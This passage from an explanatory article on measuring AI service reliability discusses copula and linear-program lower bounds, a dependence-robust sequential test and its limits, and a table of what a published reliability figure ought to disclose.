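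They simulated data from that second distribution and calculated 95% lower bounds from the copula. The bound was at or below the true 33.0% in 36% of simulations with 250 jobs, but in only 1% with 2,000 jobs, because more data made it settle just below 39.2%, which was too high. When the copula was the correct model, the bounds held in 94% to 96% of simulations, and the linear program's bound held every time.

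Bhardwaj and colleagues chose the second distribution because it is the worst one consistent with the pairs, so real errors will usually be smaller. Data on all three agents together would also reveal the problem. But the beta-binomial and mixed models above have the same weakness if an operator uses them to estimate bad days, because the two services compared earlier had the same average and ρ but very different worst days.

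The same paper gives a sequential test, based on bets like those described earlier, that doesn't require jobs to be independent. Its null hypothesis is that the next job's chance of success, given the results so far, never exceeds a target. Rejecting that hypothesis is evidence only that the chance exceeded the target for at least one job. For example, suppose a coin toss decides whether all of a service's jobs succeed or all of them fail. The long-run success rate across such services is 50%, but the test will certify half of them as better than 50%. That result is correct for those services in their current state, but it doesn't show how often a service will be in that state.

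### What a reliability figure should state

Since no method removes every assumption, readers need to know which ones a figure depends on. For the log with overlapping users and days, a complete statement might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Estimate | 95% of tasks succeeded, plus or minus 0.8 points |
| Unit of sampling | Users, drawn in proportion to their number of tasks, with 20 tasks from each |
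| Number of clusters | 500 users and 30 days |
| Period | 1 to 30 September, with one software version throughout |
| Task mix | The share and success rate of each task type, and the share of tasks in long or resumed sessions |
| Assumed dependence | Outcomes can be related within a user or a day, but not otherwise |

Readers can use the number of clusters to see when an interval depends on very few users or days. A customer whose work differs can use the task mix to reweight the result. The period and version limit how long the figure remains useful. Bhardwaj and colleagues likewise restrict their bound to the jobs, model versions and arrangement of agents that they tested. If the claim is that a serious failure never occurred, the statement should also include the prior probability of dependence, because it can greatly change conservative Bayesian bounds.

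Publishing each outcome with a coded user and day would let others check the assumed dependence, which they can't do with a single percentage. When Chandrahas compared nine language models on MMLU, a large knowledge test, only their total scores were public. Chandrahas therefore had to reconstruct each model's results as independent successes and failures, which lost any correlation between questions.
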